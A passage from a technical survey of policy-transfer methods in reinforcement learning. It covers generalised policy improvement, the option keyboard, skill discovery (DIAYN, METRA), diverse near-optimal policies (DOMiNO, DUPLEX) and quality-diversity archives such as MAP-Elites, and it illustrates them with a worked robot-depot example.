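The loss can reach this bound with the original second depot. Suppose that the set is {A} and only glass has value. The true action values are 0.90 for a trip to A and 0.84 for a trip to C. With errors of 0.03 in opposite directions, both estimates are 0.87. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of C, it chooses C at every step and earns 0.30 instead of 0.90. The loss of 0.60 equals the bound, 2 × 0.03/0.1. With γ = 0.99, the bound for the same error would be ten times as large, although the range of the rewards would limit the actual loss.

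If the members' values are off by up to ε, the set-max rule loses at most 2ε, because it chooses a policy only once. So GPI is guaranteed to keep its advantage over the set-max rule only when the values are exact. A cautious user can run both for a few episodes with the new reward and keep whichever gets the higher return.

### The worst reward for GPI

Finding the worst reward is easy under the set-max rule, because the value of a set is convex in w. GPI's value has no such simple form. When w changes, GPI may choose different actions and so collect different features. At a weight vector where two actions' scores tie, the policy's return may exceed that score by more after one action than after the other, so its value can jump. Computing GPI's value even at a single w requires running the policy or solving for its ψ, because the members' vectors alone do not determine it.

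Zahavy and colleagues write that they do not know how to compute the worst reward for GPI, but they bound GPI's worst-case value from both sides. The lower bound is the set-max rule's worst-case value. The upper bound is what GPI earns under the set-max rule's worst reward, since GPI can earn no more than that under its own worst reward. For {A, B} at the original second depot, the set-max rule earns −0.668 under its worst reward, while GPI switches to site C and earns −0.423. GPI's true worst-case value is −0.424, just below the upper bound.

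GPI can't raise the worst-case value beyond what the finished procedure already achieves, because the length of the shortest vector in K limits GPI too. GPI helps a finished set by lowering regret under other rewards. In the grid world of Zahavy and colleagues, the set-max rule reached the limit of −1/√d, so the worst-case value of GPI was also −1/√d. Their plot shows GPI above that limit only because the plotted value is for the set-max rule's worst reward, which may not be GPI's.

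### The option keyboard

GPI misses the quarry because it uses the same weights in every state. A robot rewarded for glass can get there by using weights that penalize glass for one step. At the depot, the weights (−1, 0) select the drive, because following C afterwards would collect the least glass. At the quarry, the weights (1, 0) select the 2 kg load. The robot then earns 0.947 with a set that contains only C.

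*The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a general method. Each base policy is like a piano key, and a weight vector that combines several policies is like a chord. A higher-level policy, the player, picks a weight vector. The keyboard applies GPI with those weights until an extra "stop" action scores highest, and then the player picks new weights. Ordinary GPI corresponds to a player that never changes the weights. The player learns from the task's actual reward, which doesn't have to be linear in the features.

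Their first test is a grid where an agent has to keep two nutrients within set limits by eating three kinds of food. The agent may seek a nutrient, avoid it, or ignore it, so m nutrients can require 3^m separate skills. The keyboard had only two base policies, one for each nutrient, and its player chose among eight combinations of weights. The test compared the keyboard with Q-learning on ordinary actions and with Q-learning that could only choose between the two base policies. Which Q-learning agent did better depended strongly on the nutrient limits. The keyboard made good use of the base policies even where they helped little by themselves.

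In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot walked to a target that moved whenever the robot reached it. The three base policies made the robot walk in directions 120° apart. Players with four, six or eight directions to choose from learned faster than a method that controlled the joints directly, even counting the base policies' training. Players with more directions learned more slowly but ended with better results. The keyboard mostly used a single base policy when the chosen direction was close to that policy's direction, and combined policies for directions in between.

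In these experiments, the researchers chose the base policies by hand, and each player had to learn its own task. If the set must handle any linear reward, the player also needs a way to respond to a new w, and someone has to decide which base policies to train.

### Choosing the base policies

In 2025, Alegre and colleagues addressed both problems with the option keyboard basis (OKB). Its meta-policy takes the state and the task's weights w, and returns the weights z that GPI should use in that state. It needs no further training for a new linear reward. Always returning z = w gives ordinary GPI, so the best meta-policy is never worse than GPI, although a badly trained one can be worse.

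The algorithm alternates between training the meta-policy and adding base policies:

1. Train one base policy, for example with equal weights on all features.
2. Train the meta-policy on the corner weights of the behaviours that the keyboard can already produce. New behaviours create new corner weights, so repeat this until none remain.
3. At each corner weight, check whether the keyboard can produce an optimal policy. If some action in some state would earn more than the fully trained meta-policy's choice, it can't.
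4. If the keyboard passes every check, stop. Otherwise, train a base policy on one of the failed weights, remove any redundant members, and return to step 2.

The check in step 3 does not require knowing the optimal policy. If the keyboard could produce the better action, full training would have found it. When several weights fail, the algorithm picks the one with the largest average possible improvement.

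The depot with the quarry shows how much this can save. With the unit ball as W, its exact cover contains five policies: visiting A, B or C every time, and driving to the quarry for either load. Each is the unique optimum for some reward. A keyboard with C alone can produce all five, because the weights in the table above select every action at both places. OKB provably never needs more base policies than the cover if base training is perfect and the meta-policy learns every optimum the keyboard can express. But it doesn't always need fewer. Alegre and colleagues mention a problem with separate corridors, where every reward requires a different corridor and OKB needs as many base policies as the cover contains.

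They also state that the keyboard is much more robust to errors in ψ than GPI is. This is plausible for moderate errors, because the meta-policy learns from actual returns and can adjust its weights to compensate. But some errors make an action impossible to select. If the estimate for visiting C in the table were (0.32, 0.31) instead of (0.30, 0.30), it would lie inside the triangle formed by the estimates for the other three actions at the depot, and no weights would select C.

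### How the basis performed

Besides SFOLS, the method for building covers, Alegre and colleagues tested a version of OKB that trains base policies on random weights. OKB's lead over SFOLS grew in the robot-arm task even though OKB used half of its interactions for the meta-policy.

Two other environments, the ore-collecting problem Minecart and the driving task Highway, had three features each. In Minecart, with 25,000 interactions per iteration, OKB came close to the best mean return with two or three base policies. The version with random weights did almost as well in Minecart but clearly worse in Highway, which used 100,000 interactions per iteration, so careful selection matters in some environments. In the robot-arm task, though, OKB's advantage over random selection shrank as the number of targets increased. Alegre and colleagues attribute this to the greater flexibility that more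 features give the keyboard.

A sample run in Highway shows why learning to choose weights can be easier than learning to choose actions. The car had to drive fast and stay in the right lane. It followed a base policy for speed for 10 steps while the right lane was occupied, switched to a second base policy to move into that lane, and returned to the first about 10 steps later. During the first 10 steps, the weights hardly changed, while the actions kept switching between steering, accelerating and doing nothing.

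These results support using the keyboard to get good average performance with few training rounds, but they do not test its guarantee. The experiments measured mean return rather than worst-case regret, and they ran step 2 for only five rounds. They also did the step 3 check on random samples of past experience, which can miss a single state where the keyboard fails.

The number of base policies also understates the storage and computation required, because the user has to store the meta-policy and run both it and GPI at every step. In these experiments, all the base policies shared one network that takes w as input, so a smaller basis reduced the number of training rounds but not the number of networks. Alegre and colleagues report that total computation time was comparable to or lower than for competing methods, because OKB had to learn and evaluate fewer policies. A designer who wants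 to inspect each behaviour before deployment can test five separate policies one by one, but a keyboard with one base policy may produce behaviour that nobody has seen.

### One independent policy for each feature

Alver and Precup's independent-policy basis needs no meta-policy for linear rewards. It contains one policy for each feature, but the features must be independent. Each feature must be 0 on the first step and either 0 or a fixed positive number on every later step. From every starting state, the agent must also be able to collect everything that counts towards any one feature without triggering the others. The i-th policy trains on a reward with any positive weight on feature i and any negative weights on all the others.

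If the environment is also deterministic, Alver and Precup prove that GPI with these policies achieves the highest possible total reward for every w. With eight features, the agent needs only eight policies, however large the exact cover is. But this total is undiscounted, so a policy that takes a long detour to collect the good items gets the same total as one that collects them quickly. The discounted regret may therefore still be above zero.

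Negative weights on the other features are essential. In the grid with red and green items, Alver and Precup also trained a pair of policies that each collect one colour and are indifferent to the other. Those policies pick up the other colour along the way, and the pair failed on rewards that penalise one colour. Adding three more policies to the recommended pair did not improve performance.

At the depot the features are not independent, because every site supplies both materials, so the theorem does not apply there. Alegre and colleagues left this method out of their other comparisons for the same reason. They included it in one test with a non-linear reward, where the agent had to collect all items of one type before any of the other. A meta-policy trained for this task succeeded with either basis but learned faster with OKB, while DQN failed. In a similar task used earlier by Alver and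 Precup, DQN succeeded and their basis matched its final performance. DQN may therefore have failed in the later test more because of its training budget or setup than because the task was difficult.

### When the reward does not fit the features

A fitted w can be badly misleading if the reward isn't linear in the features. Suppose a buyer at the original second depot pays 1 for any load of up to 0.7 kg and nothing for a heavier one. Only C earns anything. A least-squares fit to one trip to each site gives w = (0.24, 0.32), which predicts 0.25 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.17 for C, so the user would run B and earn nothing.

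The large gaps between predicted and actual payments would reveal the problem. In this example, adding a third feature that equals 1 on every trip makes the fit exact, with negative weights on both materials. The feature requires no new estimates, because its entry in ψ is 1 for every policy. More generally, if the fitted reward is within δ of the true one at every step, each member's value is off by at most δ. The set-max rule then loses at most 2δ compared with the best member, and GPI loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ).

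Another solution is to store more about each policy. In *Successor Feature Representations*, Reinke (2021) proposes learning the discounted probability of each feature vector rather than only the expected totals. The user can then apply any function of the features to those vectors and average the results. For the buyer above, it is enough to know that all of C's loads weigh 0.6 kg. Reinke proves a guarantee for transfer to new tasks and reports better results than ordinary successor features, even on linear rewards. The method still adds up rewards step by step, so it does not cover preferences about final totals, such as equal amounts of glass and metal over a month.

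The keyboard also works for some non-linear rewards. Alegre and colleagues prove that their basis can produce the optimal policy if the action that policy takes in each state is also optimal for some linear reward. It can fail for other non-linear rewards. For example, if a fourth site at the depot supplied 0.4 kg of each material, and a buyer paid only for exactly that load, no weights would make the robot go there. The site's features lie inside the triangle formed by A, B and C, so another site always scores at least as high.

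### Learned features and changed dynamics

When the designer cannot name suitable features, the agent can try to learn them. In the four-room experiment, Barreto and colleagues also tested agents that learned features from the first 20 tasks. They reached good performance sooner than the agent given the correct features from the start, possibly because the learned features were active almost everywhere and so gave a denser training signal.

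The later tasks drew their rewards from the same distribution as the first 20, which favours learned features. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also found a significant benefit from transfer, but the features its agent learned for a policy depended on that policy. This is a serious limitation for worst-case methods, because if the features describe only what earlier policies encountered, the search for the worst reward covers only rewards that those features can express.

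Changes in the dynamics affect ψ but not w. If a flood closes the road to A, that policy collects nothing, but its stored ψ is still (0.9, 0.1), so the set-max rule keeps selecting it whenever glass is valuable. The user can detect this without seeing any reward by comparing the features the policy collects with its stored ψ. Estimating ψ again corrects the scores but doesn't replace the useless policy.

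### One policy that takes the reward as input

Instead of a small set of policies, a designer can train one network that receives w along with the state and can, in principle, represent a policy for every reward. Universal successor features approximators, which Borsa and colleagues introduced in 2018, learn ψ(s,a,w), the successor features of the policy for w. On a new reward, the agent takes the action with the highest w·ψ(s,a,w).

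The forward-backward representation of Touati and Ollivier (2021) also learns the features. Its backward network turns each state into a vector, and its forward network predicts the agent's future visits in terms of those vectors, given the current state, an action and a task vector z. To get z for a new reward, the agent averages the backward vectors of sampled states, each multiplied by that state's reward, so it needs reward samples but no formula for the reward. Behaviour foundation models apply this kind of training to large datasets, so one model can handle many rewards without training on each.

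Such a network would have zero regret for every reward it can represent if it were exact. With limited capacity and training, its regret varies with w, and good average results are weak evidence about the worst case. Suppose a network for the original second depot does well for almost all non-negative weights but wrongly chooses C in a region that makes up 1% of them. A test on 100 random weights misses that region 37% of the time. A user who has A and B as separate policies can choose the better one and get at least 0.473 for any non-negative weights that sum to 1, while C earns 0.3.

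The network's worst reward is hard to find because the network's features, like GPI's, change with w. With a small set, one accurate ψ vector per member is enough to compute the worst-case value over all of W.

In their 2025 experiments, Alegre and colleagues took their base policies from one network with w as input, so they nearly compared the two approaches. For linear rewards, however, they compared only ways of choosing and combining base policies, and did not report how well the network did when given each new w directly. Their results show that a keyboard can improve on GPI with the same kind of network, but they do not show whether a small set beats a reward-conditioned policy.

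A designer can also use both by training the network, fixing w at a few values, and treating each resulting policy as a member of the set. After estimating each member's ψ from new episodes, the designer can compute the set's worst-case value under the set-max rule. For a new reward, the user runs the network with the new w for a few episodes and keeps the resulting policy only if it earns more than the best fixed member.

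## Policies rewarded for being different

The methods described so far choose policies by what they earn under the worst reward, at a corner weight, or over a sample of tasks. Other methods reward policies for behaving differently from one another. Researchers expect a varied set to contain a useful policy for whatever task comes next.

### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent learns a set of policies, called skills, without any task reward. The best-known method is DIAYN ("diversity is all you need"), which Eysenbach and others introduced in 2018. The agent draws a skill label z at random and runs that skill. A classifier sees the states the agent visits and estimates which skill is running. The agent's reward in state s is

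log p(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label and p(z|s) is the probability the classifier gives it after seeing s. The reward is high in states that give the skill away, so each skill learns to go where the others seldom go. DIAYN also rewards random actions, so that skills have to differ in the states they reach and not merely in their actions.

With an exact classifier, the average of this reward is the mutual information between skills and states, which measures how much seeing a state reduces the uncertainty about the skill. At the second depot, let the site the robot visits count as the state. Any two of the policies A, B and C then have a mutual information of one bit, the most that two skills can have:

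| Pair | Mutual information | Distance between ψ vectors | Mean value over random reward directions | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 bit | 1.063 | 0.338 | 0.245 |
| A and C | 1 bit | 0.632 | 0.201 | 0.539 |
| B and C | 1 bit | 0.539 | 0.171 | 0.632 |

Mutual information doesn't favor A and B, so a search for two skills could just as well return A and C. Their regret is 0.539, slightly worse than the 0.532 of a single policy that tosses a coin between A and B. The classifier can tell the sites apart perfectly, but its reward doesn't depend on how much glass or metal each site supplies.

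### Which corners the skills reach

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where such skills lie. They describe each policy by the discounted share of time it spends in each state, so their polytope is K for the case where every state has its own feature. They measure how far one distribution p lies from another distribution q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

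D(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

Mutual information is the average divergence of the skills from their own mean distribution. To maximise it, an algorithm should put probability only on the policies farthest from the mean, so all the skills have the same divergence. Every skill therefore lies at a corner of the polytope, so it is optimal for some reward.

This equal distance limits the number of skills. With |S| states, the mean has |S| − 1 free coordinates, and the common distance is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, so |S| skills determine all the unknowns, and another corner would be at the same distance only by coincidence. Barring such a coincidence, the algorithm finds at most |S| different skills, and any further ones are copies. The 100-cell grid with four actions would have at most 100 skills, while the polytope could have up to about 10⁶⁰ corners. The algorithm can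 also find fewer than |S| skills, as in one of the paper's three-state examples, where only two skills receive any probability because a third would lower the average divergence.

Running the best skill for a new reward can therefore have large regret, no matter how many skills the designer requests. Eysenbach and colleagues tried two simple remedies. The first was to include actions in the mutual information, but in their example the skills still reached only three of six corners. The second was to train a separate policy to repeat each possible transition, but none of those policies was optimal for a reward function that rewarded two of three states equally.

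### The average as a starting point

The skills' mean distribution has a worst-case guarantee of its own. Suppose an agent starts from a state distribution ρ, an adversary picks any reward on the states, and the agent then moves to a new distribution ρ*. Its cost is

regret of ρ* + D(ρ*‖ρ)

The second term represents the effort of adapting. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the initialisation that minimises the worst-case objective is the mean distribution of the skills that maximise mutual information.

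The agent can always move to an optimal distribution ρ⁺ for the reward, which leaves no regret and incurs a penalty of D(ρ⁺‖ρ). Its total penalty therefore never exceeds the divergence of the farthest achievable distribution from ρ. The adversary can force exactly that penalty by picking the farthest ρ⁺ and setting the reward in each state to log(ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)). So the best starting distribution is the centre of the smallest KL ball that contains the polytope, and by a classical theorem of information theory, this centre is the skills' mean.

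The depot's best single policy under worst-case regret is the coin toss between A and B, which is also the centre of the smallest ordinary ball around K. The KL centre visits each site a third of the time. It has a regret of 0.555 without further learning, slightly worse than the coin toss.

In the theorem, the adapted agent has no regret under the worst reward, and the entire penalty comes from the distance it has moved. The guarantee is about this distance, and it assumes that the agent moves directly through the space of state distributions. Eysenbach and colleagues call this assumption idealised, because a real agent changes a policy's parameters and has to explore to learn how that changes the states it visits. The guarantee also requires the best possible mixture of skills. If the designer kept only A and C, their average would never visit site B, and the divergence of policy B from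 that average would be infinite.

### When more information brings less reward

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee about average performance for users who simply run the best skill. Suppose each state's reward is random and independent of the others, with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. The best skill's return, averaged over these rewards, is then at least about half the mutual information, measured in nats. For A and C, the mutual information is ln 2 = 0.69, so the bound is about 0.34, while the exact average return is 0.98.

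The bound cannot rank sets of skills. In one counterexample, an agent can reliably reach either of two states from one starting point, or less reliably reach any of three states from another. The first starting point offers more information, but the second offers a higher average return.

The result also requires rewards that treat all states alike. At the depot, the value of a trip depends only on two prices, so the rewards of the three sites are related, which is why pairs with equal information have different means in the table. Ji and colleagues prove that when rewards favour some directions over others, a state can offer an arbitrarily large amount of information but almost no gain from choosing a skill. The same can happen in continuous spaces, where a thousand skills that each stop at a slightly different point are easy to tell apart but earn nearly the same return under a smooth reward.

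Later methods address this last problem by rewarding distance as well as distinguishability. METRA (2024) learns a map f from states to vectors that limits how far f can change in one step, and gives skill z the reward

(f(s′) − f(s))·z

for moving from s to s′. This is a linear reward with weights z, so METRA in effect trains a policy for every direction in a space of features that it learns itself. The user's reward may still depend on something those features leave out.

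Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization*, build on METRA with a method called RSD. A second learner proposes the skills to practise and tries to maximise what the paper calls regret:

value of skill z now − value of skill z one training stage ago

This score measures recent progress rather than the gap to an optimal policy, so a skill that has stopped improving scores zero even if it is far from optimal. The score is useful for deciding what to practise next, but it doesn't bound worst-case regret.

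Zhang and colleagues tested whether the skills could reach given locations in mazes without further training. In a two-dimensional maze, RSD reached 81% of the goals, compared with 78% for the better of two METRA versions and 13% for DIAYN. In a similar maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the success rates were 51%, 45% and 4%. On open ground, where every direction is equally promising, RSD covered less area than METRA. The large improvement over DIAYN supports rewarding distance. The smaller improvement over METRA suggests that choosing skills by progress helps in mazes. These success rates are averages over goals, and even RSD missed about half the goals in the robot maze.

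### Different ways to do one task well

Two policies can differ simply because one of them is useless. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the designer already has one task reward, and looking for several good ways to earn it:

maximise the diversity of ψ¹, …, ψⁿ, subject to every policy earning at least α times the optimal task value

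The algorithm trains the first policy on the task alone, then adds policies one at a time. Each new policy maximises a diversity reward computed from the earlier policies while keeping its task value above the limit, with α = 0.9. To enforce the limit, the agent trains on a weighted sum of the two rewards. As it learns, it gives the task reward more weight if task value falls below the limit and the diversity reward more weight if task value is above it.

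Zahavy and colleagues compared four diversity rewards with no diversity reward at all:

- **Robustness** uses the worst reward for the current set, as in the worst-case procedure.
- **Discrimination** pays the policy when a classifier based on ψ can identify it, as in DIAYN.
- **Average** uses the weights −(ψ¹ + … + ψᵏ)/k, so it penalises features that earlier policies collect on average.
- **Minimum** pays, at each step, the lowest of the numbers −ψⁱ·φ, so it compares the step with the earlier policy it resembles most.

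They present the last two as explicit measures of diversity. However, when the set has one member, robustness, average and minimum all reward the direction −ψ¹, apart from a transformation that keeps the rewards bounded, and so lead to the same second policy up to that transformation. The average reward stays closely related to robustness in later rounds. Its weights are the negative gradient of ½‖x‖² at the equal mixture of all members, so it follows the plain Frank-Wolfe method towards the shortest vector, while robustness follows the fully corrective version.

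Suppose the task at the depot rewards only glass. Every policy then has to bring back at least 0.81 kg per trip. The allowed region is a small triangle whose corners are the policy that always goes to A, one that goes to C on 15% of trips and otherwise to A, and one that goes to B on 11% of trips and otherwise to A. Starting from A, robustness and average both add the policy that sometimes visits C. They choose it again in every later round because it brings back the least, so they never find the one that sometimes visits B.

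Neither addition prepares the robot for an unknown reward. Adding the policy that sometimes visits C lowers worst-case regret over the unit ball only from 1.063 to 0.976, and adding the one that sometimes visits B lowers it only to 0.943. The near-optimality limit keeps all the policies close to A, so the set is useful to someone who wants glass but is flexible about how to get it.

### What the initialisation criticism shows

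Zahavy and colleagues conclude that robustness and discrimination are sensitive to initialisation and may converge to suboptimal solutions. Their argument is different for each.

Zahavy and colleagues show that the discrimination objective is convex in the state distribution of each policy. Minimising a convex function is easy, but maximising one can leave the search at a local maximum, where no small change improves the objective even though a better set of policies exists. They add that the local maxima may all be good in practice, and they treat the result as an observation about the problem rather than proof of failure.

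The worst-case objective has no such local maxima because, as the same paper proves, the worst-reward loop is a fully corrective Frank-Wolfe method. The set it finds can still depend on the first policy. In the depot example, the first policy decides whether the run ends with C alone or with all three policies, but the worst-case value is the same either way. Ending with C alone is suboptimal only if the aim was a varied set, so the criticism applies to using the worst reward as a diversity reward, not to the worst-case objective.

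The experiments give limited support, because none of them varies the initial policy. Zahavy and colleagues trained eight policies in sequence, for a million steps each, on simulated walker and dog bodies. When the walker had to stand, robustness added no variety after three iterations. Discrimination produced some variety, but less than the explicit rewards. With the minimum reward, the walker learned to stand on both legs, stand on either leg, spread its legs and stamp. The dog stood on three legs in several ways, whereas without a diversity reward it always stood on four. All but one of the walker's policies met the 90% limit.

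The researchers judged variety by watching videos and did not repeat runs with different seeds. Their results show that the explicit rewards can produce visibly different behaviour, but not how often robustness fails or whether the starting policy was the cause. Alver and Precup's 13 final sets, found from different first rewards, are better evidence that the outcome depends on the starting point.

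The explicit rewards do not remove the underlying weakness either. At the depot without a task limit, if the set contains only C, the average and minimum rewards both lead the robot to train C again. They probably did better on the walker partly because positions and velocities can be negative. Once the hull of the policies surrounds the origin, the worst reward is zero and gives no direction for training, while the equal average is usually not zero. The average can be zero if two policies have opposite features, and the minimum reward was designed for that case.

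### From DOMiNO to DUPLEX

Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, kept the near-optimality limit but replaced correlation with distance. DOMiNO trains all the policies together in one network and maximises half the sum of squared distances from each ψⁱ to its nearest neighbour ψʲ. The diversity reward for policy i is

φ·(ψⁱ − ψʲ)

This rewards the policy for moving further in the direction in which it already differs from its neighbour. In the glass task, it would favour the policy that sometimes visits B over the one that sometimes visits C, because the first is farther from A.

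By itself, this force pushes policies as far apart as the task limit allows. A second version controls the spread by multiplying the reward by 1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³, where ℓ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is the distance the designer wants. This makes policies repel each other when they are closer than ℓ₀ and attract each other when they are farther apart.

Maximising distance is also convex maximisation, as a lemma in *Dual-Force* (2025) confirms, so DOMiNO has the same theoretical difficulty that the DeepMind group found in DIAYN. Suppose the depot's task is to bring back as little as possible, so the first policy is C, and the designer sets no limit on the second policy's performance. If the second policy starts training near B, its reward has weights (−0.2, 0.5). B is optimal for those weights, so the policy stays at B. If it starts near A, the weights are (0.6, −0.2), and it stays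 at A. The more diverse result is A and C, which are 0.632 apart, but its regret is still 0.539.

*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) points out that DOMiNO's 90% threshold also requires a positive task value. If the best policy earns −0.424, the threshold is 90% of that, or −0.382, which no policy can reach.

Zahavy and colleagues report that DOMiNO's sets of policies were robust to changes in the environment and in the simulated body. A robot with several ways of walking may still have one that works after it is damaged, a benefit that worst-case rewards do not provide. But the researchers did not compare DOMiNO with other groups' methods.

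*Diversifying AI* (2023) applied the idea to chess. It trained a team of varied, strong agents based on AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, to test whether the team could solve more puzzles than a single agent. The team solves a puzzle if any member does, much as a set-max user needs only one good policy. But in chess the goal is always to win and the positions change, so the team covers hard positions rather than unknown preferences.

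In *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX*, Leon, Riccio and colleagues (2024) extended DOMiNO to settings where the task requirements and the dynamics vary between episodes. They argue that DOMiNO must either store average features for every task or learn successor features, which makes training unstable. They also found its way of enforcing the task limit unsatisfactory in complex problems, where an unusual behaviour may need a lot of practice before it earns any reward.

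DUPLEX, by Leon and colleagues, gives the network a description of the current context and compares policies only within the same context. It scales the diversity reward to the size of the task reward and gradually reduces it as performance falls below the limit. It also adds a term for randomness to the successor features ψ to make their estimates more reliable. With this term, w·ψ no longer equals the policy's value, so a designer who wants to reuse the set for new rewards should estimate ψ again without it.

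They tested DUPLEX in the driving simulator Gran Turismo 7 and on two simulated robots, with gravity and height limits outside the training range. They report that it was the only method to learn driving styles that were both different and competitive, and that it outperformed the alternatives in the unfamiliar conditions. These results support diversity as protection against changed conditions, but the researchers did not measure regret over a family of rewards. *Trajectory First* (2025) uses the same formulation, maximising the distance to the nearest policy under a constraint on task performance.

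### Does either goal bring the other?

Optimising worst-case value need not produce a diverse set, since C alone is optimal at the depot. Low worst-case regret, however, requires at least two very different policies. Let D be the distance between the two corners of K that are farthest apart. If a set has regret ε over the unit ball, its hull comes within ε of both corners, so at least two members must be D − 2ε or more apart. The rest of the set can be near-copies of these two.

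The opposite implication, from diversity to low regret, needs stronger conditions. If the ψ of every deterministic policy is within ε of the ψ of some policy in the set, the set's regret is at most ε. Repeatedly adding the most distant policy until none is farther than ε from the set therefore also gives low regret. This holds only if the distances use the features that determine the reward, the search finds the most distant policy, and no task limit excludes part of K. DIAYN does not measure such distances, DOMiNO is not guaranteed to find the most distant policies, and all the near-optimal methods exclude most of K by design.

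Even when these conditions hold, more distance does not always mean less regret. Among deterministic pairs at the depot, the most distant pair, A and B, has the lowest regret. Randomising both policies by mixing 30% of C into each lowers the regret further, but it also reduces the distance between them from 1.063 to 0.744, so a reward for distance would discourage it.

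## Quality-diversity archives and trained populations

Quality-diversity (QD) search divides the possible behaviours into compartments and looks for the best policy in each. Policies in different compartments never compete, so they don't need a diversity reward for being unlike the others. Population methods also train many policies at once, although some do so only to produce a single good one.

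### How MAP-Elites fills an archive

The standard QD algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The designer supplies two measurements. The fitness of a policy is usually its return under a training reward. Its behaviour descriptor is a short vector, such as the share of time that each of a robot's feet touches the ground. The designer then cuts the space of descriptors into cells, each of which can hold one policy. The cells can form a regular grid, or they can be Voronoi cells, where each cell contains the points closest to one of a list of centres. The algorithm has six steps:

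1. Generate some random policies, run them, and place each one in the cell that matches its descriptor.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its policy.
3. Change the copy's parameters at random (mutation), or combine it with another policy (crossover).
4. Run the new policy and measure its fitness and descriptor.
5. If its cell is empty, store it there. Otherwise, keep whichever of the two policies has the higher fitness.
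6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out or enough cells are full.

Suppose the robot at the second depot picks a site at random on each trip, so a policy consists of three probabilities. Fitness is the metal collected per trip, and the descriptor is the glass collected per trip, divided into four cells, each 0.2 kg wide, between 0.1 and 0.9 kg. The archive holds a policy that splits its trips equally between A and C and collects 0.60 kg of glass and 0.20 kg of metal. A mutation that shifts 20% of trips from C to B yields 0.56 kg of glass and 0.30 kg of metal. The new policy is in the same cell and collects more metal, so it replaces its parent. Shifting another 20% from A to B yields 0.40 kg of glass and 0.44 kg of metal. This policy falls in an empty cell, so the archive keeps both it and its parent.

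Mouret and Clune argue that searching all the cells together helps each of them, because a mutated copy of one cell's policy can be the best found so far for a distant cell. They also warn that some cells may stay empty. A cell can be empty because no policy behaves that way or because the search failed to find one, and the archive does not show which. MAP-Elites also needs many evaluations, and Mouret (2018) tried to reduce that number in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*.

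### What a perfect archive would guarantee

MAP-Elites comes with no guarantee for unknown rewards, but one follows if the search has found the best policy for every cell that any policy can reach. Suppose the value of a policy under the new reward is

a · fitness + g(descriptor), with a ≥ 0

where g changes by at most L times the distance between two descriptors. The optimal policy belongs to some cell, of diameter h. The policy stored there has at least the same fitness, and its g is at most Lh lower, so the user loses at most Lh.

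The function g does not have to be linear. For example, a buyer might want as close to 0.5 kg of glass per trip as possible. The perfect archive at the depot contains a policy that brings exactly 0.5 kg, while A, B and C all miss that target by at least 0.2 kg.

The perfect archive at the depot consists of B and three mixtures of A and B, which bring 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 kg of glass. Policy A is missing because the 0.7 kg mixture is in the same cell and brings more metal. A user who wants only glass therefore gets 0.7 kg instead of 0.9 kg, the largest loss the bound allows. Policy C is missing because a mixture with the same amount of glass brings twice as much metal. A user for whom both materials are a nuisance would have wanted C. The bound does not cover this user, because it requires a ≥ 0 and such rewards give the fitness a negative weight. Over the unit ball, the four policies in the archive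 have a worst-case regret of 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.245 of A and B alone.

A designer can remove the restriction by putting every feature in the descriptor. Every linear reward is then a function of the descriptor, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. For features between 0 and 1, keeping regret to at most 0.1 requires 225 cells with two features and about 6.4 million with five. Many cells would stay empty, and most of the others would hold policies from the interior of K, which are not needed for any linear reward.

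### Versions for reinforcement learning

Random mutation is a slow way to improve a neural network with thousands of weights, so in 2021 Nilsson and Cully introduced PGA-MAP-Elites, which adds policy gradients. These change the weights in a direction that should raise the return. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) lists three additions to the basic algorithm: a buffer that stores experience from every evaluation, a pair of critics (networks that estimate action values) trained on that experience, and a variation step that follows the critics' gradient. In each round, this step produces half the new policies, and ordinary mutation and crossover produce the rest (*Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

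According to *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), PGA-MAP-Elites evolved good neural-network controllers in cases where mutation alone had failed. But the gradient always points towards higher training reward, so it improves the policy within a cell, and the algorithm finds new cells mostly by chance.

*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* replaces the archive with one network that receives a target descriptor z as input. For each z, the method QDAC maximises the return while keeping the policy's average features within a distance δ of z. It trains the policy on

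(1 − λ) · value − λ · ‖ψ − z‖

where ψ includes the factor 1 − γ, and both the value and ψ start from the current state. The weight λ rises where the policy misses its target and falls where the policy meets it. At the depot, with metal as the training reward and a target of 0.5 kg of glass, the ideal result is an equal mixture of A and B.

Successor features matter here because many targets are averages that no single step can match. A foot is either on the ground or off it, so the robot can only meet a target of 60% contact over many steps. When the researchers removed the successor features and penalised the distance from the target at every step, the robot could only keep each foot on the ground all the time or off it all the time.

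Multi-Objective MAP-Elites (MOME) stores several trade-offs in each cell by keeping a Pareto front of policies instead of one policy. A new policy enters a cell if no policy already there dominates it, and it can displace several policies at once (*Improving the Data Efficiency of Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity through Gradient Assistance*, 2023). *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) stresses that the aim is a front within each cell, not one front for all behaviours.

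This is worse for a designer who needs a small set, because 100 cells with ten policies each hold 1,000 policies. *Multi-Objective Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (2025) describes two ways to limit the number of policies in a cell. The original MOME drops policies at random, and a later version drops the one in the most crowded part of the front. A related method, MOME-PGX, also learns a separate policy gradient for each objective. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) extends the approach to archives without a fixed grid.

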